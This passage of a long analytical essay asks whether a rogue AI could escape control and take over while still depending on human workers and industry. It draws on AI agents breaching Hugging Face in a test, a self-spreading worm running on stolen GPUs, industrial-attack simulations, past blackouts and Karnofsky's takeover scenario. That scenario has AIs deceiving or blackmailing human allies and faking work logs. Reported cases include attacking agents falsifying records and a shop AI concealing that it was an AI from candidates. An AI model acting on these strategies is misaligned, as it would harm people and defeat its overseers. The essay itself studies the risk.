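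Hugging Face found the intrusion sooner. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI, and found no tampering with the models it offers to the public. Its investigators reconstructed more than 17,000 events but couldn't tell which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

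Some reported details of the attack may still be wrong. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied on often-unreliable AI agents to read more than a thousand very long records. About 7% of the records they assessed contained small passages that the attacking agents had falsified. METR also couldn't explain why so many of the attacking agents stopped at about the same time on 12 July, so it is unclear how much longer the attack would have lasted if they had kept running.

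AISI acted much faster once it had an alert, but by then the agents had been misbehaving for about three days. The alert came from general security monitoring because nobody had set up live monitoring for this test. AISI said that in several cases only human vigilance stopped the agents from succeeding. In a separate exercise on a copy of its own systems, AISI reported that a basic commercial alarm flagged none of the AI agents' activity as a security problem, while a more advanced one flagged some of it.

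Neither incident involved an AI that was hiding because it wanted to survive. The agents were noisy, and a more patient attacker might have avoided the alerts that exposed them. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal essay by one of the investigators, calls the attack "a major warning shot" and suggests that there may not be another. OpenAI and AISI also controlled the computers running the models, so they could shut the agents down once they understood what was happening. They might not have that control in a real takeover.

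### From computers to machinery

AISI has also tested attacks on an *industrial control system*, the computers that operate physical equipment such as pumps and substations. Its simulation, Cooling Tower, requires seven steps. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested never finished it. That version got stuck in the office computers, so the result is little evidence of how it would handle the industrial ones. AISI reported that the later version finished in 3 of 10 attempts and was the first model to do so.

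Like The Last Ones, this was a small network without active defenders. A simulation also can't show how a real plant would respond. Plants use many kinds of equipment, some of it decades old, and often have mechanical safety devices that a computer can't control. Operators may be able to switch to manual control. Earlier attacks on real infrastructure are a better guide to how much physical damage hackers can do.

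Attacking a plant is also much easier than running one. An attacker may need only a few commands to stop a pump. To keep the pump working for a year, an AI would have to respond correctly to thousands of small changes, and someone would have to replace the seals. Cooling Tower is therefore evidence about whether an AI could disrupt industry, but it provides very little evidence about whether an AI could run industry after people are gone.

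### Nearly every computer within weeks

By late 2026, AI agents had entered a real company's systems, and a small model in a laboratory had spread and run itself on stolen GPUs. Evidence that an AI could keep its access against alert defenders is weaker, and the evidence that one could control industrial equipment comes from simulation. No experiment has combined all five steps.

Byrnes was predicting what a superintelligence could do, so the failures of today's models don't refute him, though their successes do make his claim more plausible. The agents in the Hugging Face attack found several weaknesses that the software's makers hadn't known about and so couldn't have repaired. If hacking ability keeps doubling every few months, a future AI will find many more.

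"Nearly every computer" within weeks is still a very strong claim. The worm took about five days to reach half of a 33-machine network. It spread at a roughly steady pace and then slowed down, so the experiment doesn't support treating those five days as constant doubling and extrapolating, which would give a billion machines in a little over five weeks. The fastest ordinary worms haven't come close either. In 2017, WannaCry hit hundreds of thousands of computers within days, less than 0.1% of the world's total. A superintelligence would have many more ways in, though it would also face machines that are switched off, disconnected or unusual.

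Byrnes's critic argued that an AI caught hacking would face serious consequences. Someone would almost certainly detect an attack this large. If each machine the AI attacks has a one-in-a-thousand chance of raising an alarm that someone investigates, the AI would have a 37% chance of attacking a thousand machines unnoticed, but about a 0.005% chance with ten thousand.

What happens after detection is less certain. If the AI still runs only on its developer's computers, one investigation could end the attack, as it did at AISI. OpenAI's slow response shows that the developer must also understand what it has found. Once copies run on other people's machines, defenders have to find and remove them one by one, and any copy they miss can reinfect cleaned machines. The worm then grows if it spreads faster than they can remove it. Guan and colleagues didn't measure whether removal could keep up,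 because nobody in their test network was removing copies.

The critic's objection is strong for an AI that hasn't escaped but much weaker for one with thousands of independent copies. This supports the critic's view that a dependent AI would work hard to subvert its operators from inside the company. Defenders will also have better AI, as Hugging Face already did, and can disconnect important systems from the internet if desperate enough.

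Byrnes's scenario could work even if the AI took over far fewer computers than he estimates. If the AI fits on one chip, a small share of the world's GPUs could run thousands of copies, and a few thousand important accounts might give it access to banks, laboratories and power companies.

### The people who keep stolen computers running

Guan and colleagues call their worm self-sustaining because it runs on stolen computing power and each new infection costs the attacker nothing. The owners of the infected machines still pay for them. Electricity for 50,000 H100 GPUs, for example, would cost about $31 million a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, based on a draw of 35 megawatts before cooling. The owners also replace broken fans, repair network links and restart crashed machines, none of which the worm can do. It survives the loss of an infected machine by moving to another one that someone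 else maintains.

This works well while people are alive and don't notice the theft. If those people died, most infected machines would stop once the grid and any backup generators failed. Copies that relied on a model running elsewhere might become useless even sooner, when they lost their connection to it.

Spreading to more machines protects an AI against people who delete its copies one at a time, but does little against a blackout, which would stop most of the copies at once. The AI would still need robots and sites with their own power. Hacking could help it find those sites, and could help it order equipment for them as long as there were still people to make and deliver it.

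## What past cyberattacks and outages did to physical systems

Hackers have cut the power to hundreds of thousands of homes, stopped a steam turbine and erased the computers that ran container ports. In each case people got the systems working again, usually within hours or days. The table compares three attacks with two accidents, one of which caused a far larger blackout than any confirmed cyberattack.

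| Case | Cause | People or machines affected | Duration | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian power grid, December 2015 | Attack | About 225,000 customers | Several hours | Staff ran the grid by hand |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Attack | Firms in dozens of countries; at the shipping company Maersk, about 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers | About ten days to rebuild Maersk's network | Staff reinstalled the software |
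| CrowdStrike update, July 2024 | Accident | About 8.5 million Windows computers | Hours to about ten days | Staff restarted many machines one by one and deleted a file |
| Blackout in Spain and Portugal, April 2025 | Accident | More than 50 million people | Up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain | Operators restarted power plants and brought in power from France and Morocco |
| Polish energy sites, December 2025 | Attack | At least 30 wind and solar farms, two heat-and-power plants and a manufacturer | A short outage at one plant; no customers lost heat or electricity | Staff reset controllers and reloaded backups |

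### What the attackers broke

The attackers in Ukraine probably spent more than six months inside the networks of three electricity companies, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the American industry body E-ISAC and the security institute SANS. They stole passwords, learned how each company's control software worked, and used it to open circuit breakers at the substations. They also corrupted the devices that carry commands to those substations, so staff couldn't close the breakers from the control room. The companies restored power within hours by switching to manual operation. E-ISAC and SANS rated the effect on Ukraine's power system as low. But some of the corrupted devices were beyond repair, and all three companies were still running under constraints when American investigators reported two months after the attack in CISA's *Cyber-Attack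 Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*.

Ten years later, attackers in Poland damaged equipment at many more sites but interrupted less service. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency response team, describes how they broke into 30 wind and solar farms, which often still used factory-set passwords. They loaded corrupted software onto some controllers, which then restarted endlessly, and deleted files that others needed to run. Grid companies lost contact with the farms, but the turbines and panels kept generating. Even if all the farms had stopped, the grid would have remained stable, according to CERT Polska. At a large plant that heats the homes of nearly half a million customers, security software blocked a program designed to erase the company's data.

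A smaller plant came closer to real harm. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, traces the attackers' route from a wind farm through a private mobile network to the plant's controllers. The attackers explored the plant's systems for a week, then stopped the steam turbine and the water treatment system and locked the controllers with a password. The staff at first blamed contractors working there, but began repairs at about 7:30 a.m., while the attackers were still in the network. The 50,000 residents who rely on the plant did not lose heat.

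Victims may take a long time to learn who attacked them. CERT Polska blamed a group linked to Russia's Federal Security Service, while the security firms ESET and Dragos pointed to a different group, according to The Hacker News (2026). If an AI attacked a power plant, investigators might spend weeks trying to trace the attack to a foreign government.

AI seems to have played at most a small part in the Polish attacks. Analysts suspected that a language model had written part of a program that the attackers used against the manufacturer, but that program erased data and didn't operate machinery. The best evidence that an AI can attack industrial controls still comes from simulations such as AISI's Cooling Tower.

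No one has reported that any of the three attacks destroyed a generator or a large transformer. The lasting damage was mostly to data and control devices, which are fairly easy to replace. But hackers can also destroy machinery. Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010, wrecked roughly a thousand centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant by changing their speed while the operators saw normal readings. In a 2007 test at Idaho National Laboratory, engineers destroyed a large diesel generator with commands that repeatedly connected it to the grid out of step. Manufacturers can take years to deliver a large transformer, so an attack that destroyed hundreds of them could cause a blackout much longer than any in the table.

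### A larger blackout, by accident

The Spanish government's inquiry into the 2025 blackout found no sign of cyber-sabotage by foreign actors (Euronews, 2025). In ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a panel of European regulators and grid operators blamed a combination of technical weaknesses. Power plants disconnect automatically when the voltage gets too high. Many of the Spanish plants had been helping to hold the voltage down, so each disconnection pushed it higher and triggered others. Spanish operators had spare equipment that could have lowered the voltage, but they had to switch it on by hand and ran out of time.

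According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, the grid lost more than 2.5 gigawatts of generation in about 78 seconds and then collapsed. That was about a tenth of Spain's supply at the time. The outage was also much larger than the one in Ukraine. If each Ukrainian customer represents three people who lost power for six hours, the 2015 attack caused about 4 million person-hours without power. Fifty million people without power for ten hours is 500 million person-hours, more than a hundred times as many.

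So a fairly small loss can bring down a whole grid if it happens where and when the grid is vulnerable. An attacker who understood the grid well might need to hit only a few targets. But the Polish attackers could have stopped generation at 30 sites without causing a national blackout.

The Iberian blackout also shows how many people a day without electricity can kill in a rich country. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) cites eight reported deaths and estimates that about 167 more people than expected died in Spain over the next two days, with a plausible range of 28 to 300. It found no increase in Portugal. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) had earlier estimated 147 excess deaths over three days, but with enough uncertainty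 that there may have been no increase. A blackout of several weeks would kill far more people per day, because hospitals, water pumps and food shops can get by on backup power and stocks for a day but not for several weeks.

### Who did the repairs

Most of these recoveries required skilled people who could work without the systems that had failed. Operators restart a dead grid using plants that can start without outside power, then reconnect customers gradually to keep supply and demand in balance. In Spain, this failed in at least six areas, which operators had to restore from neighbouring zones, according to Power Magazine. In Portugal, the two plants able to start by themselves did so only after earlier attempts had failed, one about three and a half hours into the blackout and the other about five, according to a timeline from ENTSO-E (2025). The work slowed further because phone systems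 failed at power plants and local grid companies. Even so, the grid was supplying 99.95% of Spanish demand by seven the next morning, according to the grid operator Red Eléctrica (2025).

NotPetya was a self-spreading program that made computers unusable by scrambling their data. According to its chairman, the shipping company Maersk still moved about 80% of its usual volume while it rebuilt its network, because employees did by hand what the computers had done. To rebuild, Maersk needed a copy of the records that control who can use its network. By luck, one copy survived in Ghana, where a power cut had taken the office offline before NotPetya could reach it.

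In July 2024 CrowdStrike, which sells security software to companies, sent out a faulty update. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later, but computers that had already crashed often couldn't download the correction. Someone had to restart each of these machines in a special mode and delete the faulty file. If all 8.5 million affected computers had needed 15 minutes of work, the repairs would have taken more than 2 million hours. The real figure was lower, since some machines recovered after repeated restarts and technicians could repair others remotely.

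An AI that had killed these people, or driven them away, would need robots to replace them. A thousand robots working day and night would need about three months to do 2 million hours of repairs, if they worked as fast as a technician and were already next to the computers. The AI could leave most office PCs broken, but it would have to repair any locked controller in a power station it depended on.

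People weren't decisive every time. At the large Polish plant, software stopped the attack before anyone had to repair anything, and in Spain the operators were too slow to prevent the collapse. An AI that controlled the switches might have done better in those 78 seconds. I therefore expect automation to take over preventing failures well before it can handle recovery, which involves more travel, improvisation and work on broken equipment.

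In nearly every case, the people doing the repairs also had help from places or systems that still worked. French power reached part of the Spanish border about an hour after the blackout began. The Polish plant had backups, and CrowdStrike was still able to explain the fix. A superintelligence that attacked every country at once might leave no one with such help, so these cases may make humanity look more resilient than it would be against that kind of attack. The AI would lack outside help too if it needed the same grids.

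### Disabling society and keeping its industry

The three largest disruptions spread well beyond the systems that failed first. Attackers planted NotPetya in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it halted container terminals in several countries and interrupted vaccine production at the drug company Merck. The White House put the total damage at about $10 billion. The CrowdStrike update grounded flights and forced hospitals to postpone treatment. The Iberian blackout stopped trains, traffic lights and telephones. The Ukrainian and Polish attacks spread much less, probably because the outages were small or short.

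Chip factories are among the parts of the AI production stack most sensitive to disruption. In 2018 a variant of the WannaCry worm got in during the installation of a new machine and stopped production at several TSMC factories for up to three days. During the Texas winter storm of 2021, the local utility cut power to Samsung's factory in Austin, which needed more than a month to return to normal production. A factory can therefore lose several weeks of chip production after a few days without electricity, even when its staff, suppliers and customers all survive.

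To disable society, an AI would probably have to stop electricity, transport or communications over a large area for weeks. If it still depended on human industry, this would also stop most of its suppliers of chips, robots and power equipment. *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, a 2023 essay, predicts that superhuman AI would defeat humanity with quite ordinary weapons, but it treats automating the economy as the hard part, as Byrnes's critic did.

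One reply is that the AI could attack selectively. One commenter on the essay suggested that it could automate only the industries it uses, not food or medicine. Another imagined AIs sabotaging food production and logistics until most people starved, froze or went without medicines.

Both suggestions make sense for an AI whose machines already do the work it needs. Before then, it would be harder for the AI to be selective. Technicians in a chip factory need food, so the AI would have to spare the farms, lorries and shops that supply them, and those that supply the workers at the gas plant, the power station and the port. It could ration some of this. Perhaps it could starve one country while keeping another running, but AI Impacts pointed out that chips come from a few key companies spread across the world.

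Past attacks give mixed evidence about how precisely attackers can choose their targets. Stuxnet spread to about 100,000 computers but damaged only equipment that matched the Iranian plant's configuration. But NotPetya, which the United States blames on Russian military intelligence, also hit Russian companies, including the oil producer Rosneft. The attackers may not have cared whom they hit, and a superintelligence that did care would presumably write more careful code.

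However, careful code controls only which computers fail, and the AI would also have to predict how those failures affect everything that depends on them. The accidents are better evidence about this than the attacks, because the people involved wanted to keep things running. CrowdStrike knew its own software and still crashed millions of its customers' computers. In the half hour before the Iberian blackout, grid operators calmed some dangerous swings in the flow of power, but the same measures raised the voltage that later brought the grid down. Since experts have broken systems they were trying to protect, an AI attacking half of a system could easily break more than it intended.

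Such accidents are rare. CrowdStrike had sent out similar updates for years without a comparable failure, and Europe hadn't had a blackout this severe in more than twenty years. An AI with far better models of the grid might make fewer mistakes than human operators. But operators mostly keep a grid in conditions they have seen before, while a selective attack would push the whole economy into conditions with no earlier case for the AI to learn from.

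None of the attackers attempted a selective attack on the world economy, so these cases don't show whether one is possible. The attackers wanted to cause disruption and left the repairs to their victims. The cases do suggest that an AI attempting a selective attack before it had enough robots would want the repair crews alive and at work, along with most of the people who feed and supply them. It would then need a way to make them cooperate.

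## Whether AI could rule through human workers

An AI has five main ways to get people to work for it. It can pay them, persuade them, deceive them, threaten them, or hold an office whose orders they already follow. A technician might repair a substation because she needs the wages, thinks the AI governs well, believes the order came from her manager, fears for her family, or knows that the law puts the AI in charge of the grid. The repair restores power whatever her reason, but pay fails if money loses its value, a lie fails if someone exposes it, and a threat fails once people doubt that the AI can carry it out.

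If some mixture of these worked, an AI could take control first, keep people at their jobs and automate later. This is consistent with the dependence argument but makes it much less reassuring, because people could lose control while every mine and power station still needed human workers.

### Outnumbering people without robots

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, that AIs no cleverer than people could win by outnumbering them. He imagines an AI that can do anything a person can do remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computing than running it, so the company that trained it could use the same computers to run a huge number of copies. Karnofsky assumes 10³⁰ operations for training and 10¹⁴ operations per second for each copy. The number of copies that could run for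 a year is then

10³⁰ ÷ (10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 320 million.

That is about 6% of the world's working-age population, and the copies could earn money to rent more computers. The inputs to this estimate are rough, but even if each copy needed ten times as much computing, there would be 32 million, far more than any company employs.

These AIs would need somewhere safe from shutdown, which Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters". Human allies could rent the property and officially own it, so the authorities might see nothing unusual. The AIs could win allies by deceiving them, blackmailing them, or sincerely promising to treat them well after the takeover. They might also break into the company's servers and fake evidence of useful work while they used the machines for their own plans. From there they could recruit more people, earn more money, and build weapons and robots.

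Karnofsky sets aside why AIs would do this and assumes that they coordinate with one another. By "defeat" he means that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. Enslaving or containing people would disempower them, but AIs that killed everyone might not last long afterwards. If they ran on H100 chips at full speed, 320 million copies would need about 32 million chips and 22 gigawatts of electricity before cooling, roughly the output of 20 large nuclear reactors. The AIs would keep their advantage in numbers only as long as people kept the power plants running. So even if Karnofsky is right about who would win, the AIs would have to govern people for some time before they could replace them.

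### AI managers in a shop and a café

Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI systems by letting them run businesses, has some of the most direct evidence on whether people will work for an AI. It began with seven office vending machines. AI agents chose the stock and prices, and could pay the company's staff a fee to do physical tasks such as restocking, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025).

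In April 2026 the company opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. It gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. Stan (2026) reported in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude, chose the stock, prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. Luna watches the shop through security cameras and sends employees written instructions.

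Hiring seems to have gone smoothly. Luna posted job listings and interviewed people by phone, according to Blooloop's *Andon Market*. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, it didn't volunteer that it was an AI and admitted this only under pressure, such as when candidates asked it to turn on its camera. It treated suppliers the same way.

Luna was much worse at managing the people it had hired. It approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop without staff and forced it to close, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. It also wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it. One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, and Luna excused the lateness until Andon Labs told it to look for its own rules. It then proposed only a verbal warning. Someone at Andon Labs replied that formal conversations had already taken place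 and asked Luna to consider whether the employee was "really the right fit". Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at the company carried out.

From the logs, the firing looks more like a decision by Andon Labs than an early glimpse of life under an AI boss, which is how *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) presented it. The company's chief executive, Lukas Petersson, admitted that the question was leading, according to *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US* (The Indian Express, 2026).

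Luna had little power over its workers, one of whom described it to Pirate Wires as "a damn near non-entity". Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?* reports another incident, in which an employee who was alone in the shop announced that they were going out. Luna told them to come straight back, but a camera soon showed the shop open and empty. Luna could complain and keep a record, but it couldn't make anyone stay.

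The company's café in Stockholm, which opened the same month, had similar problems. Its AI manager, Mona, ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of this. Mona also missed deadlines for ordering bread, so the staff bought pastries from a supermarket, according to ynet's *הסיוט הגדול הגיע*. Many contracts and official applications in Sweden require a personal electronic ID, which an AI can't get. In its first months Mona spent about $38,000 and took in $9,000. The company then switched Mona from Google's Gemini to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which cut the excessive orders.

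These mistakes matter for the idea that an AI could direct unskilled people through earpieces. The AI manager in Stockholm sometimes gave useless instructions, and the café coped because the baristas knew more about eggs than the AI did. A worker who knew nothing about chip factories wouldn't notice a bad instruction in one, and following it might ruin weeks of production. To rule through unskilled workers, an AI would therefore need most of the practical knowledge that skilled workers have.

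The trials are weak evidence of how well future AIs will manage, because they are small, people often stepped in, and nobody ran an identical shop with a human manager for comparison. Developers may also soon fix faults like the forgotten handbook. The more lasting result may be that people took the jobs, and that at least one stayed despite disliking the arrangement. Felix Carson, who works at the shop, called it "nauseating" but said he needed the work, according to Mint's *In a first, AI boss sacks employee at San Francisco retail store*. However, Andon Labs formally employs all the shop's workers and guarantees their pay, so its trials don't show whether people would work for an AI with no human employer behind it.

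### Persuasion

The evidence that AI can change people's minds is much stronger. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments that researchers ran with nearly 7,000 participants for AISI and the University of Oxford. They published the first results in June. In three of the experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with either a person or an AI, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

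The human persuaders had support and incentives to do well. The elite debaters, for example, chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition.

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
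| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. It wrote almost 300 words per reply and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims, which persuaded them about as well as true ones.

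In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence compared with the control group, while talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions later faded. In September 2026 the researchers resurveyed participants from the first three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, though the human persuaders' effect had disappeared. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

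Giving away 21 pence of a bonus is a much smaller sacrifice than working for an AI against one's own interests. An AI that needed someone to maintain power lines for 20 years would have to keep that person persuaded, and Hackenburg and colleagues don't know whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen the effect. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, so an AI might well have the opportunity to hold repeated conversations.

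Average effects are also a poor guide to recruitment, because an AI that needs only a few accomplices can look for people who already sympathise. If it approached a million people and one in 10,000 agreed, it would have 100 helpers. But any of the 999,900 people who refused might report it, so it would need to choose carefully whom to ask.

### How many people the AI would need

Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, but she thinks a future AI population might need only thousands, with millions of robots doing the physical work and people filling the gaps. Lee doubts that the number would ever be so low. He argues that if an AI needed only a thousand human bodies, it could replace them with robots that broke down every week and keep repairing the robots.

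Lee expected a larger number mainly because the remaining jobs would be scattered among mines, forests, telephone poles and the crawl spaces where cables run. He didn't know whether the total would be millions or hundreds of millions.

A rough calculation supports part of his argument. Suppose the AI production stack has 50,000 sites that each need one person on hand at all times, and that filling each post takes five people working in shifts. The AI would need 250,000 people, even if each did only ten minutes of useful work a day. If one travelling crew could look after ten sites, 25,000 people would be enough. The number of people needed therefore depends on how many sites need someone and how quickly, as well as on the share of the work that robots can do. Cotra's figure of thousands is possible only if robots can handle emergencies at nearly every site.

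The number of workers matters because a small group can keep a secret more easily. Suppose each worker knows about the AI's plans and has a one-in-10,000 chance of exposing them each year. With 1,000 workers, the secret has a 90% chance of lasting the year, but with 100,000 it has almost no chance. If 20 million people knew, about 2,000 of them would expose the plans every year.

Most workers wouldn't have to know they were working for an AI. A quartz miner today doesn't know which chips the quartz will end up in, and a courier doesn't ask who ordered a package. An AI that controlled a few companies could place ordinary orders with thousands of others, whose employees would then serve it with no reason to suspect it. This deception works best while the rest of the economy looks normal, and would be much harder to maintain after an open attack.

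Threats are harder to apply on a large scale. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 91,000 full-time employees for a population of 16 million, or one for every 180 people, and also relied on many informants. An AI could do the listening and reading itself, perhaps with one copy for each worker if it had enough chips, but it would still need people or armed machines to make arrests. A thousand workers in one guarded compound would be much easier to control than 250,000 spread over several continents. Cotra pointed out that once an AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, a few willing defectors or coerced workers could be enough to sustain a takeover.

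The AI would depend more on each worker if the workforce were small. If only 1,000 people could do certain repairs, 50 of them might stop a chip factory by refusing.

### The example of Stalin

An AI that needed to control tens of millions of people would do better with authority they already accept than with secrets or threats, which are both unpromising at that scale. Joseph Stalin's rise is a useful comparison. He had no unusual physical power, but officials, police and factory managers carried out his orders across a huge country.

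Stalin became general secretary of the Soviet Communist Party in 1922, which let him place loyal officials throughout the party. He sided with Zinoviev and Kamenev against Trotsky, then with Bukharin against Zinoviev and Kamenev, and by the end of 1929 he had defeated Bukharin. The Bolsheviks had already won control of the state, so Stalin never had to conquer it, and the mines and railways kept running while he took it over. In early 1923, Lenin urged the party to remove him from the post, but the other leaders kept him, partly because they were more worried about Trotsky.

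Stalin's example supports the claim that someone can gain control of an industrial workforce through offices and alliances, without any single step that everyone recognises as a takeover. But most ambitious politicians failed, so his success doesn't show that the method usually works. It took him about seven years, during which his colleagues could have dismissed him. An AI might be retrained or replaced several times in that period. An AI also can't legally hold office, so it would have to rule through a human figurehead, who might turn against it.

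Stalin's rule is also mixed evidence on how well people work under threat. When his government forced peasants onto collective farms, many slaughtered their animals rather than hand them over. The country lost nearly half its cattle and horses within about five years, and millions of people died in the famine that followed. But Andrei Tupolev designed a successful bomber while a prisoner, so coercion can sometimes produce highly skilled work. Workers in a chip factory would have many chances to sabotage it quietly, and even an AI with excellent cameras might struggle to tell sabotage from an honest mistake.

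An AI would have some advantages over Stalin. It wouldn't grow old, and it could fill thousands of advisory and administrative posts with copies of itself. Stalin constantly feared betrayal by his subordinates, but the AI's copies would have little reason to plot against one another if they shared its goals.

### Refusal, rival states and rival AIs

People might refuse to work for an AI that had seized power. In March 1920 rebel soldiers occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor of Germany. The elected government called a general strike, and perhaps 12 million workers took part. Many civil servants refused to carry out Kapp's orders, and the coup collapsed within five days. Lee hopes people would respond in much the same way if an AI tried to run society through people with earpieces.

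But the Germans of 1920 knew that a coup had taken place, and they had a legitimate government to obey instead. If an AI worked through existing companies and ministries, people might not know that it had taken power, and they might have no other government to obey. Workers also tend to follow systems they trust. Drivers for ride-hailing apps already go where software sends them, and few would notice if a different AI began to choose the routes. By the time people wanted to strike, the AI might also control the networks they would use to organise. Refusal therefore looks like a serious obstacle to a sudden, open takeover but a much weaker one to a gradual takeover through institutions people already obey.

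Other countries could intervene too. A government can cut a rival off from part of the production stack without going to war, as the United States has done since 2022 by restricting sales of advanced chips to China. An AI that ruled one country could face similar restrictions. Karnofsky replies that while the full extent of the threat remained unclear, an AI headquarters with enough weapons and human allies could deter an attack, as many small countries do. Deterrence might protect its territory, but other countries could still refuse to sell it lithography machines.

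But outsiders sometimes sell to rulers they distrust. An American firm designed Stalin's tractor factory at Stalingrad, and other Western companies supplied much of the machinery for his industrialisation. An AI with money might find many willing suppliers, particularly if they believed they were dealing with an ordinary government.

Other AIs might also defend people, or compete for power themselves. Karnofsky thinks this would offer little protection if AIs generally had different goals from humans and were willing to cooperate with each other, because only the total strength of each side would then matter. His conclusion depends heavily on that cooperation. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked together, but they all came from one company, and the defenders also had AI. AIs from different developers might have conflicting goals, and some might remain loyal to their owners. They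 could still make a deal, but each would have to trust the others to keep it after humans had lost control.

An AI that overcame all these obstacles would have disempowered humanity without replacing it. Lee thinks a society run this way could become technically possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost. The AI would need its workers throughout that period, but it would no longer have to hide its robots. It could order companies to build them and make technicians teach the robots the tacit knowledge that an AI rebuilding from salvage would have to discover for itself. As the robots learned more jobs, people would have less power to strike.

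## What forecasters and scenario studies conclude

If an AI could govern through human workers well before machines could replace them, the length of that interval matters a great deal. Nobody can calculate it with much confidence, because machines have never run a major industry without people. The available estimates are the judgements of a few informed people and differ by decades.

### Ten years or fifty

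In her Planned Obsolescence essay of January 2026, Cotra wrote that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten. She thinks that if a plague killed every human in early 2036, AI systems could probably go on growing and evolving for centuries.

When Cotra and Lee compared forecasts, Lee gave less than a 10% chance that it would happen within 20 years. His median was 50 years, and he gave a 10% to 20% chance that it would never happen. He therefore put at least a 40% chance on it happening in 20 to 50 years, and a 30% to 40% chance on it happening later.

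Cotra and Lee agree on more than these numbers suggest. According to Cotra, Lee had written that he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary thinking abilities within ten years, but he doubted that it would have enough robot bodies. He also accepts that once a good robot is in mass production, its cost falls fairly predictably each time output doubles. But Cotra suspects that existing humanoids mainly need better control, while Lee thinks nobody has yet built a prototype with human abilities. After someone does, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots.

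The time needed to build a large robot population depends heavily on when rapid growth in production starts. Here is a rough calculation, assuming that output doubles every year and no robots wear out. If growth starts from the 16,000 humanoids that manufacturers made in 2025, there would be two million robots after about seven years and 100 million after about 13. If good robot bodies are still ten years away, and production then starts at 1,000 a year, there would be two million about 21 years from now and 100 million about 27 years from now. The earlier dates fit Cotra's forecast, and the later ones are closer to Lee's. In either case, going from two million robots to 100 million takes only about six more years.

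Even 27 years is far short of Lee's median. The rest of his delay comes from problems that don't follow a production curve, such as robots that break down too often, tacit knowledge, and the possibility that matching a human body requires technology nobody has.

Cotra's forecast assumes that companies will automate the physical stack at the same time as the software, and that AI will become much better at learning unfamiliar work. She also thinks AI could invent tiny self-copying machines that bypass ordinary robots, and doubts anyone can show that this is very unlikely. Lee thinks such an invention could take decades. Slow progress in robotics would make Cotra's forecast later, but wouldn't remove all her reasons for an early date.

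### From research to production

Cotra also gives rough dates for her three thresholds for automation, which are adequacy, parity and supremacy. In Planned Obsolescence, she expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years and wouldn't be very surprised if it already had. Adequacy would be hard to notice, because a company has no reason to hand its research to AIs that can only just do it. She thinks parity might take a couple of years more, and supremacy less than one year after that.

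At parity, AI companies would in effect have millions of researchers instead of thousands. Cotra expects the resulting systems to learn new skills from far less data, including how to steer robots, mine ores and make chips. How soon AI production then passed the same thresholds would depend mainly on how fast companies could install the AI and build enough machines for it to operate.

Added together, these intervals put research supremacy about five years away, though adding best guesses is crude because the stages could overlap. Cotra thinks self-sufficiency is more likely than not within ten years, which leaves about five for the physical work. Binder estimated that an automated economy might need about that long to double for the first time, with people still helping. Cotra's schedule is possible on his figures, but it leaves little room for delay.

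There may never be a clear date on which AI becomes self-sufficient. Cotra expects a period in which machines do most of the work and nobody knows how hard it would be to replace the few people still working. Production supremacy would come well after that. She thinks that by then every country would depend on a fully automated military, and AI systems could easily take over if they wanted to.

### Signs that would change their minds

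Waiting to see whether Lee or Cotra is right would take a long time, so earlier signs would be more useful. Suppose someone finds both forecasts equally credible today, and there is still no self-sufficient AI in 2036. Lee was almost certain of this result, but Cotra also gave it nearly a 50% chance, so that person should still think there is about a one-in-three chance that Cotra's forecast was the better one.

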